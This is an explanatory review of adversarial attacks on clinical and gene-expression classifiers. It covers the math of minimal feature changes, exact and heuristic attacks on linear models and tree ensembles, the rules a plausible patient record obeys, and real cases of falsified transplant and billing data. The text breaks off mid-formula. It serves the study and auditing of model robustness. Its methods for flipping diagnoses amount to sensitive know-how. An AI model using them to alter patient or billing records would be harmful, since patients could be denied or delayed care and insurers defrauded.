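# Adversarial attacks on clinical and genomic classifiers that change a few input features

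## Diagnostic tables, gene-expression profiles and attacks on their inputs

A diagnostic classifier is a computer model that uses data about a patient to assign the patient to a class, such as "diabetes" or "no diabetes". Some classifiers work on images, but many others work on a row of numbers or codes, such as laboratory values, past diagnoses or the activity of thousands of genes. Each entry in the row is a feature. An adversarial attack deliberately changes the input to make the model give a wrong answer. When the input is a row of features, the attacker may have to change only a few of them, sometimes just one.

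Computer scientists formally described adversarial attacks in 2004, on spam filters, and have since worked mostly on images, where the attacker typically changes every pixel by an amount too small to see. Fewer papers study attacks on tabular data. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, searched for papers that introduce or apply such attacks and ended up with 53, including papers on finance and network security as well as medicine.

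### Three kinds of input

The simplest input is a table of measurements, with one row per patient and one column per measurement. *Everything is Varied* (Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues, 2022) uses a typical table of 1,422 patients who came to the emergency department of a Milan hospital in the spring of 2020. It has 18 columns of continuous values, mostly from routine blood tests, and three yes-or-no columns, one of which is the COVID-19 diagnosis that the models had to predict. Other tables also track measurements over time. *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models* (Joe, Park and colleagues, 2022) uses intensive-care records with 17 clinical variables for each of the first 48 hours, or 816 cells per patient. On average, more than half the cells in such records are empty, and software fills them with the last measured value or a default.

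Hospitals record diagnoses as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A model can receive a patient's coded history as a sequence of visits or as a very wide row with a 1 for every code the patient has and a 0 for every other code. The sample in the table below comes from *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a *Science* article that brought the subject to medical readers.

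A gene-expression profile is a list of numbers giving how active each measured gene is in a tissue sample or a cell. Each profile covers thousands of genes, but the patients are few by comparison. *Precision diagnostics in transplanted organs using microarray-assessed gene expression* describes a system that diagnoses rejection of a transplanted organ from such profiles. Its developers compared 12 machine-learning algorithms on 1,679 samples, a large collection for this field. When genes far outnumber patients, many different combinations of genes fit the training data about equally well, so the data do little to determine how the model will respond to a gene whose value is inconsistent with the others.

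| Input | Part of one patient's record |
|---|---|
| Table of measurements (invented values) | glucose 118 mg/dL; body mass index (BMI) 29; systolic blood pressure 132 mmHg |
| Coded diagnoses | 277.7 metabolic syndrome; 429.9 heart disease, unspecified; 278.00 obesity, unspecified |
| Gene-expression profile (invented values) | CXCL9 8.4; GNLY 5.1; ACTB 13.0; and so on for thousands of genes |

### From a row to a diagnosis

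Jin, Sergeeva and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare*, write the input to a neural network as a list of features, x = [x₁, …, x_N], and the output as a list of scores, one for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest score. With two classes, the model can output a single score, the probability of disease, and a threshold, often 0.5, turns it into a yes or a no.

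An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers there is, predicts diabetes from the three measurements in the table:

z = 0.05 × glucose + 0.08 × BMI + 0.01 × blood pressure − 9

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For this patient, z is 0.54 and the probability is 0.63, so the model predicts diabetes. Lowering only the glucose value to 106 reduces z to −0.06 and the probability to 0.485, which flips the prediction to "no diabetes" even though the patient's body has not changed.

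Real models are more complicated. A neural network passes the row through several layers of calculation, and a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, combines many decision trees that each compare features with thresholds. But they all still end in a score and a cut-off. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers had found working attacks on practically every type of model, including logistic regression.

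### What counts as an attack, and as a successful one

The change to the glucose value is an evasion attack: the attacker leaves the trained model as it is and alters the input. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the usual definition. For a classifier f and a record x whose true class is y, the attacker looks for an altered record x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

The second condition keeps the change within a limit ε. Without it, the problem would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the input with data from a patient whom the classifier diagnoses differently.

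The choice of p determines how the size of a change is measured. With p = 0 it is the number of changed features, k. With p = 1 it is the total of all the changes, and with p = ∞ it is the largest change to any one feature. Many papers use p = 2, the straight-line distance between the two records. These measures can disagree about which of two changes is smaller. Lowering glucose from 118 to 106 flips the prediction by changing one feature, and both the largest and the total change are 12. Lowering glucose by 6, BMI by 2 and blood pressure by 9 can produce the same flip. That changes three features and raises the total to 17, but the largest single change is only 9. Changes in different units can't meaningfully be added, so researchers normally put all the features on a common scale first.

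The appropriate measure of an attack's size depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who edits a record by hand would rather change only a few entries, so a limit on k, the number of changed features, fits that case. A limit on the largest change is better suited to images, where an attacker can alter every pixel as easily as one. A record altered within either limit may still not describe a believable patient, because real records also obey constraints such as possible ranges and fixed attributes.

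Attackers differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. The attack is much easier if those outputs include the probability, which shows whether a trial change helped, rather than only the final class. A black-box attacker can also build a surrogate model and alter a record to fool it, since the same record may also fool the real one. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model or the training data.

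Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one. The two are equivalent for a yes-or-no diagnosis but differ greatly for a classifier that distinguishes a dozen tumour types.

Suppose a model diagnoses 80 of 100 test patients correctly, and an attacker flips 60 of those 80 diagnoses without exceeding the limit. The attack success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Robust accuracy, the share of cases still classified correctly under attack, is 20 out of 100, or 20%. Some papers exclude the patients the model misdiagnosed before the attack, and would report 25%. The two figures add up to 100% only when those patients are excluded, as Dyrmishi and colleagues point out. A weak attack makes any model look robust, so measured robust accuracy is best read as an upper bound.

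Attackers can also corrupt the data a model learns from (training-data poisoning), sometimes so that a hidden pattern later triggers an answer they chose (a backdoor). Joe and colleagues did this with patterns of missing values. Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the model itself has not been tampered with.

### Who would alter a record, and why

The 2019 *Science* article by Finlayson and colleagues is still the usual reference on motives, and it starts with billing. In the United States, insurers run claims through automated checks, and providers already choose codes to get through them. Some of this is fraud, such as upcoding, which means billing for a more expensive service than the one performed. Other cases are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse, and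 to bill for the component diseases instead. In the article's illustration, replacing "metabolic syndrome" in the coded history shown above with hypertension, high cholesterol and raised blood fats changes the claim from denied to approved. Four codes differ, and none of them need be false. An attack algorithm would automate the search for such combinations.

Their other examples were hypothetical. A doctor who is sure a patient needs an opioid, but expects a risk model to block the prescription, might add codes that an algorithm has picked to lower the risk score. A drug company might alter patients' post-treatment data if regulators accepted a model's output as a trial result. Joe and colleagues add that an attacker could harm patients directly by making an emergency patient look safe, which could delay treatment.

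*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, an earlier preprint by part of the same group (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018), described American health records as split among hundreds of software vendors, with no shared way to verify that a message arrives as its sender wrote it. A value can therefore change between the laboratory and the model without anyone noticing. The 2019 article proposed storing a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the data, when the data are captured and checking the data against it later. This would expose tampering in transit, but not a false value that a doctor typed in at the start.

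In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care. No public report of one against a working diagnostic classifier seems to have appeared since, though a hospital might well miss such an attack or keep it private. The evidence on computed attacks therefore comes from experiments.

People have certainly falsified the inputs to medical scoring systems by hand, however. The closest parallel is the German liver scandal. Patients waiting for a donor liver move up the list according to their MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), a formula with three clinical and laboratory variables, and Zeier (2021), in *The Silence of Organizations*, recounts how some transplant centres manipulated them in the years around 2012. In Göttingen, prosecutors concentrated on 26 of 91 cases from 2010 and 2011. In Leipzig, according to The Irish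 Times' *Doctors suspended over suspected falsified dialysis records*, the clinic had wrongly listed 37 patients as needing dialysis. One false entry of that kind is enough, since the formula gives a patient on dialysis the maximum value for kidney function. (Germany's Federal Court of Justice later confirmed the acquittal of a Göttingen surgeon on charges of attempted homicide.)

MELD is a fixed formula, not a machine-learning classifier. But it had few inputs, its workings were public, which amounts to white-box access, and the people with a motive to manipulate the score entered the data themselves. Zeier, a senior kidney specialist in Heidelberg, puts more weight on the shortage of organs, rivalry between centres and obedience to heads of department than on money as motives. Most centres have since restricted data entry to transplant coordinators.

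In an opposite case in Houston, federal prosecutors accuse a transplant surgeon of entering false information that made five patients ineligible for donor livers. Three of them died, and two received transplants at other hospitals, according to CBS News' *Renowned Houston surgeon allegedly faked records to block patients' liver transplants*. The indictment gives no motive, and the surgeon's lawyer denies any wrongdoing. Click2Houston (2026) reported that the case was still before the court in August 2026. Courts have already decided cases involving falsified clinical trial results. A Florida doctor, for example, received 63 months in prison over falsified data on an asthma drug, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Doctor and Study Coordinator Sentenced to Prison*.

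These cases show that some insiders have the access and motive to falsify data, and that they have done it without any algorithm. A computed attack adds little where a simple false value works and nobody checks it. It becomes useful when the model has hundreds of inputs and it isn't obvious which ones to change, or when auditors would catch a crude falsification.

### Flips without an attacker

Ordinary measurement error can have the same effect. A person's blood values vary around a set point from day to day, instruments are imprecise, and sample handling affects the results. For example, blood left standing loses glucose because its cells keep consuming it. Some combination of these could remove the diabetes prediction for the patient in the invented example.

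Campagner and colleagues simulated the biological and instrumental part of this variation in their COVID-19 table. They trained seven common types of model and tested each on the original records and on versions with realistic random variation added. The best accuracy fell from 0.80 on the original records to 0.50 on the varied ones. When they trained models on 100 varied copies of each patient's record, the best accuracy on varied records was 0.79. The drop to 0.50 is surprisingly large, and part of it may be because they varied all the blood values at once and independently, whereas real values tend to move together.

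Yesil, Talli and colleagues found a much milder effect in *Impact of analytical bias on machine learning models for sepsis prediction*. When they shifted three blood measurements by the amounts that laboratory standards tolerate, their model's AUC (the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) fell from 90.6% to 87.8% at worst. The drop was not statistically significant with 211 patients. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a systematic bias shifts everyone's values the same way and so barely changes the ranking of patients, even if some individuals cross the threshold.

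Patients close to a threshold are most at risk. *Predicting hypertension control using machine learning* shows the blood-pressure history of a typical patient, who repeatedly crosses the threshold for uncontrolled hypertension within short periods. No model could be expected to predict every crossing.

Crafted changes to images can be distinguished from this kind of noise, at least in principle. Finlayson and colleagues stress that the pattern they added to a photograph of a mole would almost never arise by chance. Making this distinction may not be possible in a table with only a few columns. If a glucose value reads 106 where it should read 118, an investigator cannot tell from the record alone whether somebody edited it or the blood tube stood too long on a bench.

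## How many features must change to flip a prediction

In the invented diabetes model, changing the glucose value alone was enough to flip the diagnosis. Another patient might need changes to two or three features, and for some patients no change that the attacker could plausibly make would be enough. For a patient x, let m(x) be the smallest number of features whose change flips the prediction:

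m(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖₀ : x′ is an allowed version of x and f(x′) ≠ f(x) }

If no allowed change flips the prediction, m(x) is infinite. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies this quantity for models with yes-or-no features and calls it the minimum change required.

The count m(x) is informative only if each feature has a range of allowed values. A linear model's score is a weighted sum of the features, so an attacker who could enter any number could flip the prediction by making one value extremely high or low, and m(x) would be 1 for everybody.

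Robust accuracy at k follows directly from the definition. The model withstands every attack on k or fewer features if it diagnoses the original record correctly and no allowed change to k or fewer features flips that diagnosis. The second condition just means that m(x) is greater than k, so:

robust accuracy at k = share of patients with f(x) = y and m(x) > k

At k = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. It never rises as k grows, and the drop from k − 1 to k is the share of patients whom the model diagnoses correctly and who have m(x) = k. An accuracy curve therefore shows how m(x) varies among patients.

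### What an attack can and cannot prove

An attack that flips a prediction with three changes proves only that m(x) is at most 3, since it may have missed a flip with two. A failed attack doesn't prove that no flip exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes this empirical figure from certified robust accuracy, the share of cases for which an algorithm has proved that no flip exists within the limit. True robust accuracy lies between the two.

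Shortcut methods can miss flips that exist or find changes much larger than necessary. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) studies counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for them to get another decision. Finding the smallest such difference is mathematically the same problem as finding the smallest attack. On random forests of 100 trees trained on a breast cancer dataset with nine features, a well-known shortcut method, Feature Tweaking, found no flip for 93% of the records, although every record had one. Anyone who used this method as an attack would have thought the forest almost unbreakable. On a diabetes dataset, another shortcut method, DiCE, failed only 1% of the time, but its changes were on average 4.4 times larger than necessary (in distance, not in the number of features).

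### Why sorting is enough for a linear model

For a linear model, nobody needs a shortcut. Write the score as

s(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N

and suppose that the model predicts disease unless the score is below 0. Take a patient with a positive score. For each feature i, let cᵢ be the largest amount by which an allowed change to that feature can lower the score. This is the size of the weight times the distance that the value can move in the harmful direction. For a fixed attribute, cᵢ is 0.

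An attacker who may change k features achieves the largest drop by changing the k features with the largest cᵢ. Each feature has its own term in the sum, so changing one doesn't alter the effect of changing another. The largest drop from changing a set of features is therefore the sum of their cᵢ. Replacing any feature in the set with one that has a larger cᵢ increases this sum, so no other set of k features can do better than the top k.

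So m(x) is the smallest k for which the k largest values of cᵢ add up to more than s(x). The same argument applies to a patient with a negative score, with increases in place of decreases. Barceló and colleagues give a proof of this kind for yes-or-no features. Even with thousands of genes, the calculation takes little more than sorting the values of cᵢ.

The proof assumes that the attacker can choose each change independently. If a table contains weight, height and BMI, changing only the weight makes the record inconsistent, so the top k changes may produce a combination of values that no real patient could have.

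### A worked example

Another invented linear model has five features. Changing glucose can shift the score by at most 1.1, BMI by 0.7, and blood pressure and insulin by 0.1 each. Age is fixed. With the weight from the earlier formula, a shift of 1.1 would correspond to a glucose change of 22 mg/dL. For simplicity, these limits are the same for every patient, although in practice they would depend on how close each value already is to the end of its range.

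The model correctly diagnoses ten patients with diabetes, whose scores are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.7, 1.85, 2.2 and 3.0.

| k | Best features to change | Largest drop in score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | glucose | 1.1 | 60% |
| 2 | glucose, BMI | 1.8 | 30% |
| 3 | glucose, BMI, blood pressure | 1.9 | 20% |
| 4 | glucose, BMI, blood pressure, insulin | 2.0 | 20% |

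Changing glucose alone flips the predictions for the four patients who score below 1.1. Changing BMI as well flips three more, and adding blood pressure flips one more, for the patient who scores 1.85. Adding insulin flips none, because no patient scores between 1.9 and 2.0.

The curve falls steeply at first because glucose and BMI account for 1.8 of the total possible shift of 2.0, and seven of the ten patients score below 1.8. Both conditions are necessary. If all ten patients scored above 2.0, for example, the same model's curve would stay at 100%.

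The plateau at 20% consists of the patients at 2.2 and 3.0, whose predictions do not flip even when the attacker changes every feature that can change. Their m(x) is infinite only for the ranges allowed here. If changing glucose could shift the score by 1.5 instead of 1.1, three changes would flip the prediction for the patient at 2.2. A plateau therefore depends on both the model and the changes the researcher allows.

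An attack that happened to change blood pressure and insulin would lower the score by only 0.2 and flip no predictions. Accuracy at k = 2 would then appear to be 100%, when it is actually 30%.

### Few large changes or many small ones

Suppose a hypothetical gene-expression model uses 2,000 genes, each with a weight of 0.01. On the usual logarithmic scale for expression data, one unit is a doubling or halving of a gene's activity, so changing one gene by one unit moves the score by 0.01. An attacker limited to one unit per gene would have to change 221 genes to flip the prediction for a patient with a score of 2.2. Sorting the genes by weight doesn't help because the weights are all equal, so accuracy falls gradually as more genes are changed.

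This model is nevertheless weak against an attacker who can change everything a little. Moving all 2,000 genes by 0.2 units, or about 15% in activity, also shifts the score by 4. The general formulas make the comparison clear:

- If each feature can move by at most ε, the largest shift is ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_N|).
- If only k features can change, each by at most r, the largest shift is r × (the sum of the k largest |wᵢ|).

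The weights in the gene model add up to 20. A model with one weight of 20 and 1,999 weights of zero has the same total, so an attacker who changes every gene by the same small amount can shift both scores equally far. But in the second model, changing only the gene with weight 20 by 0.2 units moves the score by 4.

Small changes have this large an effect only when they are coordinated. If the 2,000 measurements instead had independent random errors with a typical size of 0.2 units, most of the errors would cancel, and the equal-weight model's score would typically move by only about 0.09.

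In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) compared two logistic regressions that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, both with an error rate of 1.5%. One was trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, and the other with an L2 penalty, which tends to spread the weights out. The L1 model's predictions were considerably easier to flip, which they attributed to its few large weights. This is a problem for diagnostic models, where an L1 penalty is useful because a short panel of genes is cheaper to measure and easier to explain than a list of 2,000.

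Protecting a model against one kind of change can also weaken it against the other. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained an ensemble of boosted trees on images in which they had altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels. The retrained model was much harder to flip by changing a few pixels, but easier to flip than the original when the changes were limited in size instead of number. This result comes from one image task, so clinical models may behave differently.

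### Features that act together

The sorting rule relies on each feature making its own separate contribution to the score, and in a neural network that is generally not the case. A tiny network can show why. Let x₁ and x₂ be yes-or-no features, coded 1 and 0, and let the output be

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

When both features are 0, the output is 0. Changing either one to 1 leaves the output at 0, but changing both raises it to 1. An attacker who tests the features one by one would rank both as useless. Conversely, two features can each have a large effect when changed alone, but changing both has no more effect than changing one.

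Barceló and colleagues show that networks of such units can reproduce any logical circuit, and use this to prove that deciding whether k changes can flip a neural network's prediction is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give fast methods for a large class of very hard problems, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Their proof uses the problem of placing guards at junctions on a street map so that every street has a guard on at least one end. They build a neural network with one feature for each junction, set to 1 if a guard is there, which outputs 1 only if every street is covered. Starting from all zeros, the smallest number of features that must change to flip the output is the smallest number of guards needed. Finding that number is a classic NP-complete problem.

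This result is about the worst case, so a particular diagnostic network may still be easy to attack. Approximations can also be enough for an attacker. The usual one ranks features by the gradient, though that ranking may no longer hold after a feature's value changes a lot.

The number of changed features, m(x), has no useful gradient because each feature's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the slightest change. Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026), in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers*, replace the jump with a smooth curve that gives about 0.46 for a change of 0.1 and 0.99 for a change of 0.5. They then multiply these values for each pair of features and penalise weakly correlated pairs more. This favours changes that make sense together, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure rising or falling together. However, the method no longer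 minimises m(x), because changing a single feature incurs no pairwise penalty.

### Why trees respond in steps

In a decision tree, changing a feature has no effect until the value crosses a threshold. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, illustrate this with three small trees that use age, height and BMI. Everyone who is under 40, shorter than 200 cm and below a BMI of 28 gets the same output. Someone in this group could go from a BMI of 22 to 27 without changing the output, but an increase from 27.9 to 28 could change it.

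The ensemble's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so it doesn't show an attacker how to change the features. But the attacker has far fewer values to consider. If the ensemble contains K different thresholds for glucose, they divide the glucose scale into K + 1 intervals, and the attacker needs to try only one value from each. Extreme values are also less powerful than in a linear model, because moving a feature beyond its last threshold has no further effect.

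The sorting rule still works, even with thresholds, when every tree has just one split, because the total score is still a sum with a separate term for each feature. Wang and colleagues show that the attacker can find the exact answer by choosing the most damaging interval for each feature, sorting the features by the resulting drop in score and taking the top k. The problem becomes NP-complete for the same trees if the limit is on the total or straight-line distance instead of the number of changes. The attacker then has to divide the allowed distance among features that require different amounts of it and lower the score by different amounts, as in the knapsack problem.

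The trouble starts when a tree has several splits. Here is an invented tree:

- If glucose is above 125, predict diabetes.
- Otherwise, if BMI is above 30, predict diabetes.
- Otherwise, predict no diabetes.

For a patient with a glucose value of 130 and a BMI of 31, lowering both values below their thresholds flips the prediction, but lowering only one does not, so m(x) is 2.

With a single tree, the exact answer is still easy to find. Each leaf, or end point, corresponds to a set of ranges. For each leaf with a different diagnosis, an algorithm can count how many of the patient's values lie outside the leaf's ranges, and the smallest count is m(x). In the example, only one leaf predicts "no diabetes", and both values lie outside its ranges, so m(x) is 2.

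### Exact attacks on tree ensembles

To attack an ensemble, the attacker must find a combination of leaves, one from each tree, that a single record can reach. Some combinations are impossible because, for example, one leaf requires glucose below 110 and another requires it above 125. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that finding an optimal attack on a tree ensemble involves solving an NP-complete problem, whichever distance the attacker minimises.

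The proof uses 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether any assignment of yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Each condition becomes a small tree that outputs 1 if the condition holds and −n if it doesn't, where n is the number of conditions. One failure outweighs all the successes, so the ensemble's total is positive only if every condition holds. Deciding whether the ensemble gives a positive answer for at least one record is therefore as hard as 3-SAT, and an algorithm that always found the nearest such record would settle that question too.

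They also gave an exact method that is often practical. It translates the ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The program has a yes-or-no variable for each threshold comparison and another variable for each leaf. The constraints require that a value below 110 also counts as below 125, that each tree ends in exactly one leaf, and that the leaf values add up to the opposite diagnosis. A general-purpose solver then minimises the number of changed features. They offered a faster, greedy attack that repeatedly makes the best single change until the prediction flips, but it gives only an upper limit on m(x).

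In 2015 the exact method could handle an ordinary ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees on the digit task, but on the version trained to resist attacks, it was still running after a day.

*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses constraint programming to find the smallest change that flips a prediction. The method works directly with the intervals between thresholds and discards combinations that contradict each other. It was tested on ensembles of 100 trees with up to five levels of splits, using ten datasets and a limit of 15 minutes per record. It found a change and proved it was the smallest for more than 99% of records. For one common type of random forest, the median time was between 1.4 and 11.6 seconds, depending on the dataset. Most of these tests minimised the total change, but the method can also minimise the number of changed features,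 and it was faster than the previous leading solver on both measures.

The smallest change that flips a prediction often produces an implausible record. On the breast cancer dataset, only 22% of the altered records passed a check for outliers. Requiring every record to pass raised the median time from about 2 seconds to 17 seconds.

When checking many patients against the same forest, most of the computation can happen in advance. To build their counterfactual maps, Khouna and colleagues divide the input space into boxes with a constant prediction and index them. This took about eight minutes for the diabetes dataset, and each search then took tens of milliseconds. The method can measure the total, straight-line or largest change, but not the number of changed features, so it doesn't compute m(x).

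Exact methods still scale poorly as ensembles grow. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification took from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, depending mainly on the dataset, and that the time grew exponentially with model size. The largest dataset that Khouna, Emine and colleagues tried had 57 features. A gene-expression table has thousands, but a solver can ignore genes that no tree uses. An ensemble of 100 trees with five levels of splits can use at most 3,100 genes.

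When an exact answer takes too long to compute, a bound may be enough. The algorithm of Devos and colleagues can stop at any time and report upper and lower limits on the highest score an attacker could reach. If the upper limit is on the safe side of the threshold, no attack of the permitted kind can flip that patient's prediction.

Attackers and auditors can also save time by reusing what they learned from earlier records. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) generated 10,000 altered records for each of two datasets, one of digit images and one of web spam. Fewer than 10% of the features were each changed in more than 5% of the records. Searching only the frequently changed features made attacks 7.7 times faster on average. This narrower search can miss flips that require changing other features, so a safer version of the method searches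 all the features if the first search finds nothing.

Another option is to train an ensemble that is easy to check. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) keeps the thresholds that different trees apply to the same feature far enough apart that a change of limited size can't affect two trees through the same feature. The best attack on the ensemble then splits into separate attacks on single trees, which are easy to compute.

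An auditor may also want to know what an attacker could do with one particular feature, such as a self-reported symptom. In *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026) estimate the number of regions of the input space where changing only the chosen features can greatly change the output. They tested their tool on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. The count covers every region the trees' thresholds create, including combinations of values that no patient has, so a high count doesn't necessarily mean many real patients are at risk.

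## Why changing a table differs from changing an image

The smallest number of changes that flips a prediction depends on which altered records are allowed. For an image, it is usually enough to limit how much each pixel can change. Every pixel's brightness is measured on the same scale, commonly 0 to 255, and if no pixel changes by more than a few steps, the image looks like the original and still shows the same thing. A patient's record has no equivalent single limit.

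*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference by applying the same attack to a photograph of a koala and to a row of diabetes measurements. The original and altered photographs look identical, but anyone who compares the original and altered rows can see which numbers changed.

### Columns are not pixels

A change of 10 is trivial for a platelet count of 250, large for a BMI and impossible for a blood pH of 7.4. Rescaling each column so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1 removes the difference in units, but a plausible change is still larger for some features than for others. A healthy person's blood sodium hardly varies from day to day, while triglycerides can easily vary by a fifth. One patient with an extreme value can also widen a column's range, so that the same rescaled change is much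 larger in the original units.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) compares five attacks on 11 datasets and uses a standard limit of 0.3 for three of the attacks. In an age column that runs from 20 to 80, a limit of 0.3 of the range would let an attacker make a patient 18 years older.

Other columns hold categories, such as blood group. Nothing lies halfway between groups A and B, so software typically gives each group its own column, with a 1 for the patient's group and a 0 for the rest. Changing A to B alters two of these columns but is only one change to the record. An attack designed for pixels may instead change every column slightly and produce a record with 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B.

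In *TabAttackBench*, most attacks on neural networks changed almost none of the category columns. The exception was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps along the gradient and altered about half of them. One table, on the incomes of American adults, encodes eight categorical features in 99 columns. Changing all eight categories would alter at most 16 columns, so a record with half of the 99 altered can't be valid.

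Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a single odd pixel stands out, and many image models rely on this similarity. But a table's columns can be reordered along with their headings without losing any information, so a column's position gives no clue about which other columns it should agree with. Someone has to know that haemoglobin and haematocrit are related, or a program has to learn it from many records.

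Finally, people and programs check tables and images differently. A radiologist sees an altered scan as a whole, but nobody reads a row of 800 cells that way, and a single changed gene is easy to miss in a heatmap of thousands. The koala comparison also shows the original row next to the altered one, whereas a doctor or an insurer would see only the altered row. But a simple program can reject a record because of one impossible value, such as an age of 200. This check doesn't work for images, because any pixel may take any value on the scale. Human checks on tables still matter. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) cites research with a major bank, where staff who reviewed cases by hand could stop attacks.

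### Rules that a real record obeys

Dyrmishi and colleagues divide the constraints on a record into three kinds:

- Fixed attributes, such as date of birth or blood group, have to keep their values.
- Ranges and types limit each feature separately. An age might have to be a whole number from 0 to 120, and a yes-or-no feature has to be 0 or 1.
- Relations link features to one another. BMI must equal weight divided by height squared, and systolic blood pressure must be higher than diastolic.

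In symbols, an altered record x′ is allowed if

x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every fixed feature i

lᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ ≤ uᵢ for every other numerical feature i

gⱼ(x′) = 0 or gⱼ(x′) ≤ 0 for every relation j

For BMI, g would be BMI − weight/height², which must equal 0. Adding a constraint can only remove records from the allowed set, so m(x) either stays the same or rises. For example, an attacker who wants a lower BMI must also change the weight. If the hospital's software recalculates BMI, one edit changes two columns, so k can overstate the attacker's work.

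Some relations between features are only approximate. Haematocrit, in percent, is normally about three times haemoglobin in grams per decilitre. A ratio of 3.2 is unremarkable and a ratio of 6 is suspicious, but any cutoff between them is a matter of judgement.

Whether a feature is fixed also depends on the attacker. A clerk can enter a false date of birth for a patient, even though the real date cannot change. Dyrmishi and colleagues also count a feature as fixed if changing it would be too costly or difficult for the attacker. This might be true of a date of birth that also appears in several other systems.

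Attacks designed for images ignore these rules unless someone adds them. He and colleagues used DeepFool, an image attack that searches for the smallest change that alters a prediction, on 6,513 records from the American income table. Against a neural network, it changed the person's race in 10% of the records, sex in 5% and marital status in 17%. In a dataset about criminal reoffending, it changed one person's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "greater than 45". Later attacks, such as CaFA, can enforce such rules. According to *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), CaFA also changes fewer features than earlier methods.

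### Two patients in the diabetes table

He and colleagues also attacked a logistic regression trained on a diabetes dataset with 768 patients and eight numerical features. Besides DeepFool, they used the Carlini and Wagner attack (C&W), which searches for a small change that flips the prediction, and LowProFool, which was designed for tables. They give details for two patients whom the model originally classified as not having diabetes, and all three attacks changed the prediction to diabetes for both. The table below shows six of the eight features.

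| Record | Glucose (mg/dL) | Diastolic pressure (mmHg) | Skinfold (mm) | Insulin (mIU/L) | BMI | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 19, original | 86.00 | 68.00 | 28.00 | 71.00 | 30.20 | 24.00 |
| DeepFool | 159.50 | 62.21 | 30.24 | 51.32 | 49.00 | 32.69 |
| C&W | 135.98 | 63.93 | 29.18 | 69.29 | 43.22 | 24.32 |
| LowProFool | 199.00 | 56.17 | 32.57 | 30.80 | 67.10 | 41.74 |
| Case 57, original | 74.00 | 68.00 | 28.00 | 45.00 | 29.70 | 23.00 |
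| DeepFool | 191.86 | 58.71 | 31.59 | 13.43 | 59.85 | 36.93 |
| C&W | 136.88 | 62.84 | 29.65 | 43.81 | 45.97 | 23.24 |
| LowProFool | 199.00 | 55.53 | 32.81 | 2.65 | 67.10 | 41.69 |

He and colleagues compared these values with medical reference ranges. They call the BMIs of 59.85 and 67.10 unrealistic, and the insulin values of 13.43 and 2.65 are below their range of 16 to 166. The glucose values are for a test two hours after a sugary drink, where below 140 is normal and 200 or more indicates diabetes. C&W's values are still normal. DeepFool's and LowProFool's indicate impaired glucose tolerance, and LowProFool's are just below the diabetes threshold.

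Reference ranges are a questionable test of what is feasible, because they mostly describe healthy or typical people and many patients fall outside them. A BMI of 67, for example, is rare but real. The highest BMI and glucose values in this dataset are 67.1 and 199, which is presumably why LowProFool stopped at exactly those numbers both times. A range check based on the dataset would accept them.

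The altered values are much stranger together than individually. In case 19, LowProFool more than doubled the patient's BMI and added 18 years to their age, but increased skinfold thickness, a measure of body fat, by less than 5 mm. All six altered records would also fail a simple check because they have fractional ages, while the dataset gives ages in whole years. An attacker could round the ages, but DeepFool and C&W are designed to stop just past the model's threshold, so rounding might restore the original classification.

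The attacks changed between 7.4 and 8 of the eight features on average. For DeepFool, the reason is easy to see. For a linear score s(x) with weights w₁ to w_N, the shortest straight-line path to a score of zero is

x′ − x = −s(x) × w / (w₁² + … + w_N²)

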